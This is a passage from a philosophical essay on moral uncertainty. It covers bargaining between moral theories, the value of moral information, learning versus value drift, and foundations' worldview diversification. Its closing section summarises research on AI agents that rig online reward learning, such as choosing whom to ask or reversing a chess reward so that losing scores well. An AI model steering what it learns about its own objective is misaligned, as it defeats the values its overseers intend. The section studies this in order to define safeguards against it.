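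An agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness would pay the same amount. That comparison assumes that the theories share a scale, which Lloyd thinks is impossible. The delegates can vote without a shared scale, because each only needs to know what X, Y and Z are worth in dollars under its own theory.

Now suppose that both delegates use the agent's forecast, on which the oracle is equally likely to name either theory. If it names theory 1, the agent buys 100 X, which is worth 1,000 on theory 1 and −1,000 on theory 2. If it names theory 2, the scores are reversed. Each delegate therefore expects

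0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = 0

Without the oracle, each gets 900. They would turn down a free consultation, and would pay up to $900 to prevent one.

Both calculations use the same options, credences and bargaining method. Changing only the delegates' forecast of the oracle's answer lowers the oracle's value from 100 to −900.

A binding deal would remove the delegates' fear of the oracle. If the agent had already agreed to buy Y and would keep her word, each delegate would get 900 whatever she heard. But then the answer would be useless to her, because she would still buy Y, which is 100 points worse than the best option on whichever theory she learned was true.

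### Plant's philanthropist and the replies

A commenter on Wei Dai's *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario* (2010) raised the problem before Lloyd's paper did, objecting that a moral parliament would not value information. To the parliament, learning would be like pressing a button that randomly gives some members more votes and others fewer. No member can expect to gain from pressing it, so the parliament would never spend much to do so, yet working out what is right seems worth a great deal. The commenter suggested the remedy that Lloyd later adopted, having each member predict the evidence on the assumption that its own values are correct.

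Another reader worried that this would let members decide their conclusions in advance. The reply was that a member only makes a different prediction beforehand. The result can still go against that prediction, and the member may not claim every possible result as support for its side.

Plant raised the issue again in 2022, using the example of a philanthropist who has 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours fighting poverty. She suspects that if she studied more philosophy, she would end up at 50% in each. Plant concludes that one delegate would oppose studying and the other would support it, but he has them the wrong way round, since the AI safety delegate would gain. He isn't sure what she should do. One delegate might overpower the other, or the delegate who favours studying might use its own share of her time for it. In his comparison of methods, bargaining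 gets a question mark for the value of moral information, while maximising expected choiceworthiness gets a tick.

Lloyd replied on the forum that the case is odd as described, because her forecast breaks the averaging rule. But he agreed that the difficulty remains even if her forecast obeys the rule, and offered the oracle as his solution. Plant answered that delegates who are certain of their theories would know the others are certain too, and that no oracle could change their minds. He had already suggested adding some undecided delegates, who could be persuaded. Lloyd said nobody in the model has to be persuaded. The delegates can stay certain as long as the agent's money follows her credences.

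Lloyd's argument is stronger. Undecided delegates would also be hard to fit into the model, because the philanthropist's credences in the two theories already add up to 100%, leaving no share for them.

A different commenter pointed out that bargaining can always put some value on information, namely the fee at which the delegates as a group would be indifferent between paying and not paying. He worried that this value would often be too low.

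### Which forecast is better motivated

Lloyd's delegates normally rely on the agent's evidence, according to which the oracle is equally likely to name either theory. Lloyd acknowledges in a footnote that the oracle case is an exception.

In both the normal case and the exception, each delegate should believe what the agent would believe if she took its theory to be true and kept the rest of her evidence. In Lloyd's case Risk, both delegates still give the second payment a 20% chance of arriving, because whether it arrives has nothing to do with ethics. They disagree about what an infallible oracle will say about ethics, because that depends entirely on which theory is true.

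To test this rule, suppose that instead of consulting an oracle, the agent can take a pill that will make her certain of theory 1 or theory 2 at random. Someone who wants to do what is right should pay for the oracle and refuse the pill, and delegates who follow the rule do so. Theory 1's delegate is sure that the oracle will name theory 1 but gives the pill only an even chance of favouring it, so it would pay up to $100 for the oracle and up to $900 to avoid the pill. Delegates who use the agent's own forecast value the two equally, because on that forecast each has an even chance of leaving her certain of either theory.

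The pill gives anyone who thinks there are moral facts to discover another reason to reject the shared forecast. But if the agent's credences represent a mixture of her own concerns, the oracle is rather like the pill. It would leave her devoted to one concern and working against the other, so she might sensibly prefer not to consult it.

### Unreliable oracles and confident majorities

Lloyd's case favours his view because the oracle never errs and the theories start with equal credence. If the oracle is right only 93% of the time, the agent's credence in the theory it names rises to 93%. The table shows what each kind of agent would pay for oracles of varying reliability. A negative figure is what the agent would pay to avoid hearing the oracle. The delegates own resources in proportion to credence, bargain again after the oracle answers, and use Nash's product with equal exponents.

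| How often the oracle is right | Maximises expected choiceworthiness | Delegates certain of their theories | Delegates who share the agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 93% | 0 | −11 | −237 |
| 97% | 40 | 27 | −616 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | −900 |

If the oracle is 93% reliable, even delegates who are certain of their theories would rather not hear its answer. Afterwards, the favoured delegate owns so much that it can insist on about 26 units of X or Z, although Y is still better on average. An agent who averages would keep buying Y, because the answer isn't strong enough evidence to act on. The delegates can't ignore the answer, because it has changed how much each of them owns. They could avoid the loss by agreeing in advance to buy Y whatever the oracle says, if the agent would keep to that agreement.

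Unequal credences cause a different problem. Suppose the foundation's $10 million is fixed and has to cover any research. If its head maximises expected choiceworthiness, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million of it to learn for certain whether cage-free conditions matter. If she divides the money by credence instead, the delegate who favours nets already owns $9.9 million. That delegate is certain the research will prove it right, so it expects to gain only the other $100,000 and will not agree to research that costs more. The delegate who favours hens would give up about $9.6 million for the research. But it could repay its rival only with money it will own if hens turn out to matter, and its rival is certain that they don't.

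Self-certain delegates will pay to learn, but where one theory is dominant they may pay very little. A bargainer might welcome this, because most of the $2.7 million comes from the enormous stakes on a view with 1% credence, and bargainers already object to letting such views decide where money goes. But the result is harder to accept when the decision is whether to look into the view at all, because the delegates most confident that the question is settled then decide how much to spend on checking.

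### Bargaining over the reading list

An agent also has to choose which books to read and whom to consult, and her delegates may disagree about that too.

If resources follow credence and each delegate simply wants as many as possible, delegates who are certain of their theories will not oppose any free evidence. Assuming that theory T is true, the agent's expected later credence in it is

Σ p(y | T) × p(T | y) = Σ p(y) × p(T | y)² ÷ p(T)

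The average of the squares of her later credences is at least the square of their average, which is p(T)², so the expression is at least p(T). Each delegate therefore expects to gain or stay level. The delegates may still disagree about what to spend money on. For example, a third theory gains nothing from a book that bears only on the dispute between theories 1 and 2, so its delegate would rather spend the money elsewhere.

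Delegates who share the agent's forecast have worse incentives. Suppose she gives everything to whichever theory has the majority, and theory 1 has 30% of her credence. One book is equally likely to raise this to 60% or lower it to zero. A more informative book has a one-in-three chance of raising it to 90%, and otherwise lowers it to zero. Both obey the averaging rule, but theory 1 wins half the time with the first book and only a third of the time with the second, so its delegate asks for the less informative book. A delegate certain of theory 1 would expect to win with either.

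These examples assume that the agent updates perfectly. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think people often give new moral arguments too much weight, and that self-serving bias, conformity and attachment to the status quo also make them resist arguments they should accept. A delegate who knew the agent had these tendencies could send her to an eloquent friend instead of a well-informed one.

Some lobbying of this kind is harmless. Plant reports Patrick Kaczmarek's suggestion that delegates would look for empirical facts that win over their rivals. The animal-centred delegate might have the donor find out whether vaccinating livestock also protects villagers from disease. If it does, the human-centred delegate will support more of it, and nobody's credence in an ethical theory has to change.

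### Keeping inquiry off the table

The bargaining models don't exclude inquiry. The agent can decide now to read a book, so reading it counts as an option even under the decisionism of Kaczmarek and colleagues. If she wants to decide without her delegates whether to read it, she needs a reason to treat reading differently from buying D or E.

The best reason not to let the delegates control what the agent learns is the purpose of the bargain. Lloyd, following MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, holds that the right response to moral uncertainty is whatever would be rational for a conscientious person, someone who cares about doing right and avoiding wrong. Such a person wants to know which theory is correct. Her delegates don't, because each wants only what its own theory recommends. Their shares are also supposed to reflect how well the evidence supports each theory, and the shares no longer do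 that if the delegates can choose the evidence, even by agreement.

There is one respectable argument for delaying learning. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals that people and states might make before very advanced AI arrives. Dealing early means missing what later reflection would reveal, but some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain. The same is true of insurance between delegates, which no delegate will offer once the agent knows which of them would have to compensate the others. This may justify making a deal before the agent learns, but it doesn't justify refusing to learn at all.

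A bargain can't leave out inquiry entirely, because inquiry uses time and money that the theories value. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a student, Sophie, who is choosing between a career that would help her family and one that would save strangers' lives. On their figures, it would be worth studying ethics for just over sixteen years of a forty-year career if that would settle which she should choose. She would help neither her family nor strangers during those years, which is a legitimate objection to the study under any theory that values helping either. Some methods of inquiry, such as an experiment that harms animals, may also be objectionable under some theories.

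A workable rule would let delegates object to what an inquiry costs or does, but not to what it might reveal. The agent would pay for inquiry before dividing the rest of her money among the delegates, and would choose books by how much they are likely to teach her. She would still have to decide how much to set aside. She can use the formula for the value of information to decide this only if her theories share a scale, and if the foundation decided by vote, it would spend at most $100,000 on a question whose answer might be worth millions.

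## Whether the cause of the change matters

Years after an agent strikes a deal, she may find that her credences have shifted for reasons that have little to do with anything she read or any inquiry she chose to undertake. Lloyd's recomputation gives the same new terms whether her views changed because of a good argument, a new circle of friends, or someone who stood to gain from the change. The cause also makes no difference if she keeps the deal or bargains afresh.

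Learning is a response to evidence or argument. Someone may also think of a theory that had never occurred to her, which is closely related to learning, although she had no earlier credence in the theory to revise. Drift is not a response to evidence or argument. Pettigrew (2021) gives examples in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. Some people move from the political left to the right as they age, which the playwright Alan Bennett called a "dreary safari". Someone who dislikes conformity may join the police knowing that recruits nearly always adopt their colleagues' values. In manipulation, another person deliberately causes the change for their own purposes.

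Many real changes have mixed causes. Pettigrew mentions people whose values change after a diagnosis of serious illness, perhaps because of the shock or because illness lets them see their society from the outside. A change caused by shock seems like drift, while one caused by a new view of society seems like learning, and the patient may not know how much each contributed.

### A change one can see coming

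A first test is the rule that present credence equals expected later credence. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him a binding option to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He wants to accept, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

Suppose Fernando is 80% confident that charity is the better use of the money and expects to be 30% confident when he retires. If he thinks his older self will have learned something, he should drop to 30% now, so if he stays at 80%, he can't regard the change as learning. Pettigrew thinks most people wouldn't see the change as learning either, and would have Fernando sign.

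The first view is sometimes right. Briggs describes a scientist at a small-town university who seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. The scientist knows that most people in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs concludes that if the scientist expects to find sound evidence against her hypothesis, she should lower her confidence in it now. A young radical who believes that people mellow because they find out how societies work should do the same.

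A shift can pass this test even if it doesn't come from learning. In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and indifferent about joining the army. She has noticed that people develop strong views about such careers in their twenties, and thinks she is equally likely to end up 90% or 10% confident that a soldier's life is the better one. The average is 50%, which is her credence now, and it would be the same even if her later view depended only on which friends she happened to make.

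### The reflection principle

A stricter test comes from the principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 and called Reflection. If P₀ stands for the agent's credences now and P₁ for her credences later, it requires that

P₀(T | P₁(T) = r) = r

In words, she should now have credence r in a theory on the supposition that she will later have credence r in it. The pill that makes an agent certain of theory 1 or theory 2 at random satisfies the averaging rule but violates this one, because supposing that the pill will make her certain of theory 1 gives her no reason to believe theory 1 now. Effie satisfies this second rule only if she thinks that coming to admire the army would be a sign that it deserves admiration.

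The principle has well-known exceptions. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses and the sirens. Briggs sorts the proposed counterexamples into six kinds, including forgetting and drugs that cause delusions. For example, someone eating spaghetti tonight may expect to remember later only that she has it one night in ten, but she shouldn't now lower her credence that she is eating it to 10%.

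The example closest to ethics involves a change in standards of evidence. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would leave her 90% confident that God exists. Briggs sees three ways to understand this forecast. The agnostic may expect the university to ruin her judgement, in which case she should ignore the forecast. She may expect it to teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, in which case she should defer to the forecast. Or she may expect some of both.

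For Briggs, Reflection holds when an agent is certain that what she will take as evidence will be true and that she will update on it by the ordinary rules of probability. When she is less than certain, she should subtract the error she expects from her future credence. Suppose she is 90% sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that she will believe him completely even if he is guessing. Her current credence in heads, given that he will convince her the coin landed heads, should be 95%, because he is right whenever he knows and half the time when he guesses.

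### Arguments that contain no new facts

Both of these conditions concern evidence, and a moral argument may not offer any. Someone can come to doubt utilitarianism by seeing what follows from principles she has held for years. The ordinary rules of probability are little help here because they require certainty in every logical truth, so an agent who followed them perfectly would learn nothing from a valid argument. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) restricts the principle to claims about the world and sets the formal sciences aside as a separate topic. Spohn isn't discussing ethics, but the restriction may matter there too, because much moral argument resembles a proof more than an observation.

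The agent can get round this by treating her own reaction as the evidence, as the donor did when she judged that her book had a 90% chance of favouring the correct theory. But the 90% is hard to justify, because nobody has a list of settled moral truths against which to test the donor's reactions to books.

Some changes involve neither facts nor arguments. Pettigrew compares two lifelong atheists. Bill, terrified on his deathbed, wants to call a priest. Brenda goes to the Vatican to look at art, returns day after day to Michelangelo's Pietà, and finds that she believes in God. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Brenda's values have really changed but Bill's haven't, and that fear is interfering with Bill's actions. That seems right, but a genuine change may still not be learning. Whether Brenda learned anything from the statue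 depends on whether such an experience can be evidence for God, and an atheist and a convert are likely to disagree about that.

A change can also be reasonable even when the person has learned nothing new. Fernando's partner, Franklin, currently prefers health charities to educational ones but expects to prefer educational ones by retirement, because he has watched his relatives change in this way. He considers both preferences reasonable, and the shift between them too. Pettigrew compares him to an investor whose evidence supports any credence between 44% and 47% in a stock market crash, and who moves from 45% to 46% over two hours without learning anything. Franklin has much less reason than Fernando had to guard against his older self.

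### Parfit's Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who guards against his older self. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to give it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks for her consent to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

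Most people believe that whoever receives a promise can waive it. There are exceptions, such as when a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes begs for one, because the craving clouds his judgement. In Parfit's case, the wife sees nothing wrong with her husband's judgement, so that explanation doesn't apply. Parfit argues that she can still think herself bound, because she made her promise to the young man, and the man now releasing her is at most his later self. She is like someone who promised a friend, now dead, that she would help his children.

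This reasoning depends on how much the husband has changed, whatever the cause. If he had given up socialism after reading a devastating critique, he would have lost the same ideals, and his wife could refuse him on the same grounds. The story is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that corruption and learning should be treated differently.

Parfit's case of the Russian nobleman fits moral bargains awkwardly. Parfit finds it plausible that a promise binds its maker less as the maker changes. The nobleman avoids this problem because his wife makes the promise. An agent who strikes a deal between her own delegates both makes the promise and receives it. After a large change, her earlier self is no longer there to release her, but her later self is also less bound.

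Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the problem affects the wife as well. Some twenty years have passed, and Parfit says he remembers little of his own life twenty years before. If time has turned her into a new self too, she never made the promise. Beck adds that, on Parfit's principles, her marriage vows would also have lapsed, so she might no longer be the wife whose consent the document requires. If both of them remain partly the people they were, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her. Beck sees no way to tell which is greater.

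Beck's other objection is that one self cannot bind another by a promise, yet the young man disposes of land that his later self will inherit. Parfit could answer that the document works more like a gift than a promise. A landowner who gives away his estate deprives his heirs without committing them to anything, although this young man is giving away land he doesn't yet own. The objection about the wife is harder to answer, since the case works only if she stays the same while her husband changes.

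### Weights for selves

Pettigrew's own proposal gives both the young man and the old one a say. He treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves, each with its own values. She should choose the option with the highest weighted average:

w₁ × U₁(a) + w₂ × U₂(a) + w₃ × U₃(a)

Here U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the values that her past, present and future selves place on option a, and the weights add up to 1.

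In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer, a job that her past, present and future selves would all value at 6, or join the police, a job that her past and present selves value at 2. Police work would change her, and her future self would value it at 18. With equal weights, the police job averages about 7.3, so she takes it. Pettigrew thinks equal weights make it too easy to abandon one's values, since they would sometimes require a person to learn to like an oppressive society when she could have helped to reform it. He therefore gives less weight to selves whose values are further from her present ones, and Aneri joins the police only if her future self has more than a quarter of the weight.

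By the same reasoning, Fernando would sign. His retired self also can't win just by caring more about the money, because more extreme values would be further from his present ones and so get less weight.

Past selves can have a different kind of claim, based on their sacrifices. Blandine spent years practising music and studying hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. She owes her university place to that earlier work. Pettigrew argues that people are sometimes obliged to give weight to the wishes of those whose sacrifices benefited them, provided the benefit is just, and that Blandine's past selves may be among those people.

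This strengthens the case that breaking a deal could wrong the agent's earlier self, but it doesn't clearly help in Priorities. Her earlier self made no sacrifice there, since she had equal credence in both theories and followed the deal because it looked better on both.

Weighting selves resembles weighting theories, and it needs a common scale across selves just as maximising expected choiceworthiness needs one across theories. But a theory's weight depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to be true, while a self's weight depends on past sacrifice and on how close that self is to her present one. If a sound argument greatly changes her values, her later self becomes more distant and so has less weight in her present choices, exactly as it would if corruption had changed them.

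Pettigrew accepts this because he doesn't think that values aim at an objective truth. If they did, he says, there would be no need to weigh selves. He imagines choosing on behalf of a group. If the members share the same values and differ only in their beliefs about the world, they can't call it unfair when he acts on the best-informed beliefs he can form, but they can if their values differ. On this view, an agent whose moral credences are beliefs about a moral truth need only treat her earlier credences as evidence, while one whose credences represent a mixture of her own concerns may owe her earlier self some influence over what she does now, whatever caused the change.

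If the theories in Priorities share a scale, a unit of E is worth only 0.1 more than a unit of F after the agent's credence rises to 90%, while on her earlier credences a unit of F is worth 3.5 more than a unit of E. Giving her earlier self just 3% of the weight is therefore enough for her to buy 100 F.

### Yielding to learning and holding against drift

These arguments suggest that an agent who believes there are moral truths to find should let her deals change when she learns, but not because of drift or manipulation. The case for this rule is good when the bargain is over a complete plan. Delegates who are certain of their theories will bet on what she learns but not on drift, since a cause of drift, such as a change of friends, is equally likely whichever theory is correct. Their weights therefore change only when she learns.

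The rule lets her discount a shift without deciding whether it is learning or drift, as in the case of Persi. Suppose a rise to 90% is equally likely to be either. Theory 1 deserves a credence of 90% if the rise is learning and still deserves 50% if it is drift, so the discounted credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. The table shows how much F she would buy at time 2 if she used discounted credences, after buying 100 D at time 1.

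| Chance that the rise to 90% was learning | Discounted credence in theory 1 | F bought, recomputing with Lloyd's rule | F bought, maximising expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 51 | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 66 | 100 |
| 50% | 70% | 78 | 100 |
| 0% | 50% | 100 | 100 |

An agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness should give up F only if she is more than 97% sure that the rise in her credence came from learning. Very few people could be that sure about a change in their own moral views.

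The rule is unnecessary if the agent agrees at time 2 that she merely drifted to 90%, because she should then go back to 50%, and recomputation will restore the original deal. The rule makes a difference only when she thinks, like Franklin, that her old and new views are equally reasonable, or when she doesn't accept that she drifted. It works well in Franklin's case, because neither view is better supported and an earlier deal is a reason to stay with the first. The case where she doesn't accept that she drifted is harder.

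### Who could judge

Someone who has come to accept a new ethical theory will nearly always call the change learning, since she usually finds the arguments for the theory good and can explain what she used to overlook. Her description therefore doesn't show whether she learned anything, and asking which values she would prefer to have doesn't help either. Pettigrew points out that a person who becomes a parent comes to adopt a parent's priorities and also to prefer having them. In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, Pettigrew takes up a similar concern from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. If a nudge changes someone's values, her later approval is poor evidence that the nudge was legitimate, because the nudge may have produced the approval.

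The earlier self is no more impartial than the later one. The young Russian called his future self "corrupted" before hearing that self's reasons. If the young man is the judge, no argument against socialism could count as learning. An outsider such as his wife can at least listen to both, but she has moral views too. If she is still a socialist, she will probably find her older husband's reasons weak, so the young man has largely decided the outcome by choosing her.

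A judge might do better to examine how the change happened. Predictability alone doesn't discredit a change, since a geometry teacher can predict which theorems her pupils will come to believe, just as a manipulator can predict what his victim will conclude. But a good teacher wouldn't have taught a theorem without a sound proof, while the manipulator would have pushed his conclusion however bad the arguments were. So the judge can ask whether the agent would still have changed her mind if the arguments had been weaker, or if she had taken a different job. Aneri, for example, would come to value conformity in the police whether or not it deserved to be valued. This test isn't decisive, since people do learn things in one job that they would have missed in another, but a judge can apply it without first deciding which ethical theory is correct.

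A good track record would also help. Pettigrew discusses a case from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people with the same evidence consider a series of questions. Nine of them get each question right and one gets it wrong, but nobody can predict who it will be. Someone who reaches a conclusion should therefore be 90% confident in it. If she then asks one of the others at random and they disagree, her confidence should fall to 50%, because the disagreement is equally likely to come about in two ways. There was a 10% chance that she was wrong, in which case anyone she asked would disagree, and also a 10% chance that she was right and happened to ask the one person who was wrong (a ninth of 90%).

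Pettigrew imagines replacing the other nine people with her own future selves. Her later view is then weighted by its reliability, with no extra weight for coming later. But the calculation works only because the group has a known record of right and wrong answers, and no one has such a record for moral opinions.

The young Russian could have asked his wife for a less absolute promise, under which she would refuse unless he gave her a reason that would have moved him when they married. Proof that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year might qualify, but a taste for comfort wouldn't. She knew the young man, so she could judge this fairly well without deciding whether socialism was correct. But she would also have to reject any insight that he had been too young to appreciate when they married, even if he had since gained it from the kind of education that Briggs thinks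 a person should defer to.

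## Foundations and AI systems whose values are expected to change

Institutions also revise their moral views, often after other people have made plans based on the old ones. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, divides its money among rival moral outlooks. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the pair's giving as a sign that people already distribute billions of dollars in something like proportion to their credences, although philosophers had not examined the practice.

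### Dividing money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four "worldviews" that guide its grants. One centres on global health and wellbeing, one on global catastrophic risks, one on scientific and technological progress, and one gives weight to animals. Each combines moral views with factual beliefs and a strategy, so a worldview is broader than an ethical theory. The organisation might move money between worldviews because staff have changed their minds about how science advances, even if their ethics have stayed the same.

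Open Philanthropy allocates money largely by how credible it finds each worldview, because it doubts that they share a scale. In 2018 it illustrated the difficulty with chickens. Suppose a donor has 10% credence that improving a chicken's life matters 1% as much as improving a human's, and 90% credence that it doesn't matter at all. Where her money goes depends on whether she measures value in human lives or chicken lives, and neither view gives her a reason to prefer one unit. If she uses human lives, a chicken's life is worth 0.1% of a human's on average, and a dollar can help so many chickens that most of her money may still go to them. If she uses chicken lives, a human life is worth 100 chicken lives on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the second view dominates the average and her money goes to humans.

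In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own worldview or practical aim. It expected to recommend at least half for improving the long-term future and about 10% for "straightforward charity", meaning help for poor people that doesn't rest on speculative reasoning. One way to set each bucket's share was by "the probability that one would endorse this worldview as correct" after extensive reflection. Under the averaging rule, staff who expect reflection to make them care more about animals should enlarge the animal bucket now.

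### Deals the worldviews would have made

Open Philanthropy also considered treating the worldviews as agents who make deals. In its example, a long-termist worldview, which judges grants by their effect on civilisation's long-run prospects, makes a deal with a near-termist one. The long-termist buckets get extra money if the risk of civilisational collapse turns out to be high, and the near-termist buckets get extra if it turns out to be low.

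An invented example shows why both might accept. Suppose the foundation has $100 million, finds the two worldviews equally credible, and thinks high and low risk equally likely. A long-termist dollar does three times as much good when the risk is high as when it is low, while a near-termist dollar does the same good either way. Each side scores one point for every $1 million it gets when the risk is low. If each side always gets $50 million, the expected scores are 100 for the long-termist side and 50 for the near-termist side. If the long-termist side instead gets $70 million when the risk is high and $20 million when it is low, with the rest going to the near-termist side, the expected scores rise to 115 and 55.

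The foundation never struck such a deal before it studied the risks. Open Philanthropy proposed that the foundation could still honour the deal its worldviews would have made with less information, and called this a "fairness agreement". The idea closely resembles Wei Dai's question about the deal his moral parliament might have made before anyone knew the size of the universe. It is nearly the reverse of Lloyd's recomputation, which gives the delegates all the agent's present evidence. If the risk turns out to be high, a fairness agreement gives the long-termist side $70 million. Lloyd's rule gives the long-termist side $50 million, because delegates who had known about the high risk from the start would have found nothing to trade.

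The terms of a fairness agreement between worldviews depend on what information they are assumed to have had when they made it. Open Philanthropy thought such agreements would probably favour long-termism, because the opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks seemed better and more neglected than one might have expected. But staff would have to decide what one might have expected after they had already seen the opportunities, and while holding their own views about which worldview deserved more. Open Philanthropy said it felt "quite unsettled" about how to identify fairness agreements. These agreements also respond to discoveries about the world, such as how large a risk is, and leave open what to do when credence in a worldview changes. Coefficient Giving does not describe any deals between worldviews in its current account of its policy, or claim to have a precise formula for balancing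 them.

### Trades that fixed budgets miss

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) argues that giving each cause a fixed sum every year wastes money, even when nobody's values change. Suppose moving $1 million from the second cause to the first in year 1 would produce 10 more units of good for the first and 2 fewer for the second. In year 2 the first cause has fewer promising grants and the second has more, so moving the money back would produce 4 fewer units for the first and 6 more for the second. A foundation that made both transfers would end up with 6 more units for the first cause and 4 more for the second.

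This is the swap in Priorities on a larger scale. Part of the gain doesn't require a trade. The second cause's bucket could save $1 million in year 1 and spend it in year 2, gaining the same 4 units. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan allowed this, because each bucket would have its own standard for when to spend and when to save. The remaining 6 units come from lending the idle money to the first cause. If the foundation lowers its credence in the second worldview before year 2 and reallocates its money, the second bucket may never be repaid.

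Sempere accepts that worldviews could solve the problem by trading, but regards this as a hack because the rates they agreed on would depend on arbitrary things, such as how stubbornly each side bargained. He would prefer the foundation to estimate how much it values progress in each area relative to the others and apply those values consistently across areas and years. He concedes that nobody can yet make such estimates well, particularly for speculative work on the long-term future, and recommends paying for research to improve them. He thinks better estimates would cost a foundation with tens of billions of dollars less than $10 million.

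His argument works best when only the available grants change. If the foundation's credences change too, its relative values should differ from year to year. Giving up 10 units of one good for 2 of another, and later doing the reverse, could mean that the foundation missed a trade or that it learned something. Research that allowed better comparisons could also change the foundation's credences, and therefore the exchange rate it was supposed to hold steady.

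Coefficient Giving already makes some comparisons of this kind. Its chief executive wrote in March 2026 that it had historically tried to equalise the good done by an extra dollar within causes and "sometimes across" them. He added that it still faced some zero-sum decisions between worldviews.

### What happens to a worldview's savings

Open Philanthropy gave no rule in 2018 for what happens to a bucket's savings when credence in its worldview falls. The buckets don't legally own anything, and Good Ventures' funders make the final decision about the capital. But a bucket's managers can't decide sensibly whether to spend or save unless they know what the foundation will do with the savings.

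Suppose there are only two buckets, and one saves $100 million while the other spends everything it has. Credence in each worldview is 50% and is equally likely to rise to 90% or fall to 10%.

| Rule for the savings | The saver's worldview rises to 90% | It falls to 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saver keeps everything | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| All remaining money follows credence | $90m | $10m | $50m |
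| Savings shrink as credence falls, but never grow | $100m | $20m | $60m |
| Savings shrink or grow in proportion to the change in credence | $180m | $20m | $100m |

Under the first rule, the foundation still reserves $100 million for a worldview it has almost rejected. The second rule corrects that, but penalises saving so heavily that the bucket should spend at once unless waiting would at least double the good its money does. Much of that penalty doesn't come from changed beliefs, because even if credence stayed at 50%, a bucket that saved would lose half its money to the one that spent.

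The last rule adapts one that the same reader suggested. If credence falls from 50% to 10%, a fifth of its earlier level, the bucket keeps a fifth of its savings. If credence rises to 90%, the foundation adds $80 million from later income. As long as the foundation's forecasts obey the averaging rule, additions and deductions cancel out on average, so if each dollar counts equally for the bucket, there is no reason to hurry or delay spending. The rule requires enough later income to pay for the additions, so a foundation that is spending its last money could make only the deductions.

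Annual budgets raise a similar problem, and Open Philanthropy did have a policy of usually making large cuts gradually, over several years. If a cause gets $100 million a year and the foundation now thinks $20 million is right, it might spend $80 million, $60 million, $40 million and then $20 million. Over those four years, the cause gets $120 million more than it would after an immediate cut. Open Philanthropy's reasons are that its specialists plan around stable budgets and that grantees may rely on commitments it has implied without putting in writing. Those reasons would apply even if the worldviews had never made a deal, so the policy need not be seen as giving past credences continued influence.

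Coefficient Giving's current policy is closer to bargaining afresh than to keeping deals. It presents diversification partly as a way to redirect money quickly if its beliefs shift, and says it might abandon the approach if one worldview came to seem overwhelmingly better. Such shifts are easier while its giving is growing. Its giving rose by over 50% in 2025, and a 50% rise lets a worldview's share fall from 30% to 20% without any cut to its budget. Once the total stops growing, reducing a worldview's share will mean cutting its budget.

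### An agent that steers what it learns

A foundation's staff might favour research that supports their existing views, which is also the problem with letting delegates bargain over what to research. An AI system that learns its values while acting on them can have a similar incentive built into its objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that is unsure of its reward function, the rule that scores everything it does. The agent learns about the rule from experience and tries to get the highest score on whichever rule it ends up with.

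Their example is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. The child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because doctors' rewards are harder to earn. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother, and in effect chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

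Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, what it will learn. Let h stand for a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, π for the agent's policy, and R̄(h) for the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π) × R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π, and stays the same from any later point onwards. This resembles the averaging rule for credences, with the added requirement that nothing the agent does can alter the average.

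Their stronger condition is that a process be uninfluenceable, which means that the agent learns its reward function only by learning facts about its environment. If μ stands for the various ways the environment might be, then

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The environment alone determines how likely each reward function R is, and the agent uses its experience only to learn which environment it is in. For instance, if the parents always agree and the child thinks both answers are equally likely, the child learns the same fact by asking either parent.

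A process can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is then 50% whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent, not the environment, determines which career is right.

In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it wants its own side to lose. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An unriggable process can therefore resemble the pill that makes someone certain of a theory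 at random.

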